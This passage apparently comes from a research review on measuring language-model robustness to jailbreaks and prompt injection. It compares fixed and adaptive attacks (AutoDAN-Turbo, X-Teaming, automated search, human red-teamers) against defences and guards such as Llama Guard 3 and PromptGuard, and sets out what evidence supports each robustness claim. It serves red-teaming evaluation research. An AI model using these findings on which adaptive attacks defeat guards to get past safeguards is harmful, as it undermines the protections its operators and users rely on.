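|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, Qwen3-4B, average of seven defences | 46.2% and 21.7% | 57.5% and 41.8% | 24.5 to 15.7 points |
| He and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B, average of seven defences | 30.5% and 12.4% | 35.0% and 23.9% | 18.1 to 11.1 points |
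| Le and colleagues, Llama Guard 3, X-Teaming | 25.6% and 8.2% | 50.0% and 39.9% | 17.4 to 10.1 points |
| Le and colleagues, Llama Guard 3, AutoDAN-Turbo | 25.6% and 8.2% | 98.0% and 97.9% | 17.4 to 0.1 points |

When the attacks became adaptive, the defences in the first three rows kept more than half of their effect, measured in points, while the guard in the last row lost all of its effect. In every row except Llama-3.1-8B, more than half of the increase with a defence in place also occurred without one, so most of it had nothing to do with the defence. For Llama-3.1-8B, about two-fifths of the increase also occurred without a defence.

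An undefended model can resist a fixed set of attacks and still be vulnerable to others. In the same study, Le and colleagues left two newer models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, out of their table of fixed attacks because success on them was already close to zero. But AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded 30.3% of the time on GLM-5.2 and 19.4% on Kimi K3, and X-Teaming succeeded 15.6% and 28.1% of the time, respectively.

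*AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) reports the smallest gap and isolates the effect of adapting better than the other two studies do. An attacker model wrote an injection for each of 96 scenarios, targeting a Claude Haiku model without a guard. One attempt succeeded in 55.2% of scenarios. Sending the same text up to three times raised the rate by 13.6 points to 68.8%, and letting the attacker revise the text between attempts raised it another 8.3 points to 77.1%.

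That last difference is only eight scenarios, with a 95% interval from −4 to +21 points, so the experiment doesn't establish that adapting helped. In a version whose injections contained more explicit instructions, the difference shrank to about four points.

### Why the gaps cannot be pooled

An average of these gaps would have no clear meaning, because "fixed" refers to something different in each study. Le and colleagues replayed prompts from procedures published in 2023, which developers have had years to train against. In the study by Dingeto and Leeney, the fixed text was minutes old, and the attacker had written it for the scenario it was used in. That study also had no guard to get around, so the attacker had less to gain from adapting.

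The studies by He and colleagues and by Le and colleagues also changed more than one thing at a time. He and colleagues ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but, to save computing time, ran the adaptive ones on only 40, chosen because at least one of another group of fixed attacks had already worked on them without a defence. The strongest adaptive attack succeeded on only 57.5% of those 40 cases when there was no defence. Without results for both kinds of attack on the same cases, we can't tell how much of the 20-point gap came from adapting and how much from choosing easier cases. Le and colleagues compared single stored prompts with attacks that could query the guarded model repeatedly, so their gap includes the benefit of extra attempts. In AgentRedBench, that benefit was larger than the benefit of adapting.

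A cleaner experiment would test fixed and adaptive attacks, each with and without the defence, using the same cases and the same number of attempts. The fixed text should be the adaptive attacker's first attempt, as in AgentRedBench, with a set of older stored prompts as a separate comparison.

### The case for fixed sets

One argument for fixed sets is that adaptive results depend on the attacker as well as the model. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios in the competition held by Nasr and colleagues. The best succeeded in 75%, the automated search in 69%, and the other two people in fewer than that. A developer who hired one of the two weaker attackers would have reported a safer system than a developer who hired the best one.

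Automated attackers vary too. The search by Nasr et al. succeeded 96% of the time against MetaSecAlign. He et al. ran a version of the same search against the same kind of defence and succeeded 25.0% of the time. They used a much smaller model, different cases and a limit of 200 queries instead of 800, so the figures don't contradict each other, but a paper could report either as the success rate of an adaptive attack on MetaSecAlign.

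Such results are also hard to repeat. A provider may withdraw the attacker model, and people who enter a public competition twice know more the second time. Changing the attacker model can also spoil a comparison, as it did when Franco tested Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

Adaptive tests can also be unfair, because different targets may receive different amounts of effort, whereas a fixed set gives every model the same texts. In one challenge in the competition, 9.3% of submissions succeeded on Gemini 2.5 Flash without a defence and 23.8% with PromptGuard added. A filter that only blocks text is very unlikely to have made the model easier to attack, so the participants probably sent better prompts in the defended version. A ranking based on these rates would have wrongly shown the model to be safer without the filter.

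Many people who misuse a model will copy a prompt from a website rather than invent one, so a set of public jailbreaks tests this threat almost directly. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers, even though skilled ones get past them. A low score on public jailbreaks is good evidence that this casual misuse has become harder.

Fixed prompt sets make results repeatable and comparable, but a low score on one doesn't show that a model is robust. The template's 0% on GPT-5 Mini is easy to reproduce, and every defence faces the same test, but a search breaks the undefended model three times out of four. When two models are given the same prompts, the one with the lower score may still be easier to break with new prompts.

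The attacker's skill also matters less when an attack succeeds, because others can verify a saved harmful reply without repeating the search, and one such reply disproves the claim that nobody can break the model. When an attack fails, skill and budget matter, because a weak attacker fails against weak models too. The same caution applies to the defences that He and colleagues and Le and colleagues built themselves. He and colleagues' defence kept all six adaptive attacks at or below 7.5%, and Le and colleagues' defence held X-Teaming to 7.8% on DeepSeek V4 Flash. These results are better evidence than a low score on stored prompts, but they cover only the attackers tested.

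Evaluators can also standardise the attacker and let the text of the attacks vary. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) describes how researchers already do this for image classifiers. They run AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attack procedures with no settings to adjust, afresh on each classifier, and the RobustBench leaderboard is based on it. The paper also warns that testing with only one limit on how far an attack may alter an image can mistake a failed attack for robustness. For language models, evaluators could similarly report success after 10, 100 and 1,000 queries, over several complete runs. According to Nasr and colleagues, attacks on language models are less dependable than those on image classifiers, so a standard procedure would set a minimum standard for testing, and each new defence would still need to be tested with attacks designed for it.

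### Matching the evidence to the claim

A developer can use a stored attack to check that an update hasn't brought back a known fault, but one refusal isn't enough. If the attack still worked on 10% of attempts, 29 attempts would all fail only 4.7% of the time (0.9^29), so 29 failures in a row make a rate that high unlikely. Ruling out a 5% rate with similar confidence takes 59 failed attempts in a row. The developer also needs a control, such as an open model on which the attack still works, because a broken template or a missing character would produce the same failures.

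Comparisons between two models need the results for the bare requests as well as for the attacks. The "Resilience Gap" that Maple and colleagues report is another name for the baseline-adjusted ASR. Like any difference between two rates, it can make the safer of two models look worse, so both rates should be reported with it.

The table sets out the least evidence that would justify each of five claims.

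| Claim | Least evidence it needs | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| This model has a weakness | One attack that gets a harmful reply, which a person has checked, when repeated bare requests do not | How common or easy to find such attacks are |
| A known fault has not returned | Dozens of failed replays on the new version, failed rewordings of the attack, and a control on which the attack still works | Whether the update introduced other faults |
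| Model A resists this set better than model B | The same prompts, settings and number of attempts, results for the bare requests, a judge that people have checked on both models, source models that favour neither, and a difference larger than chance would explain | Whether A also resists new attacks better |
| A defence works | The same cases with and without the defence, attacks by people who know its design, success rates at several budgets, and a test of ordinary tasks | How it would do against more skilled attackers or larger budgets |
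| A model is robust | No test can prove this. The nearest supportable claim is that named teams, including skilled people with full knowledge of the defences, failed within a stated budget | Whether an attack that nobody has tried would work |
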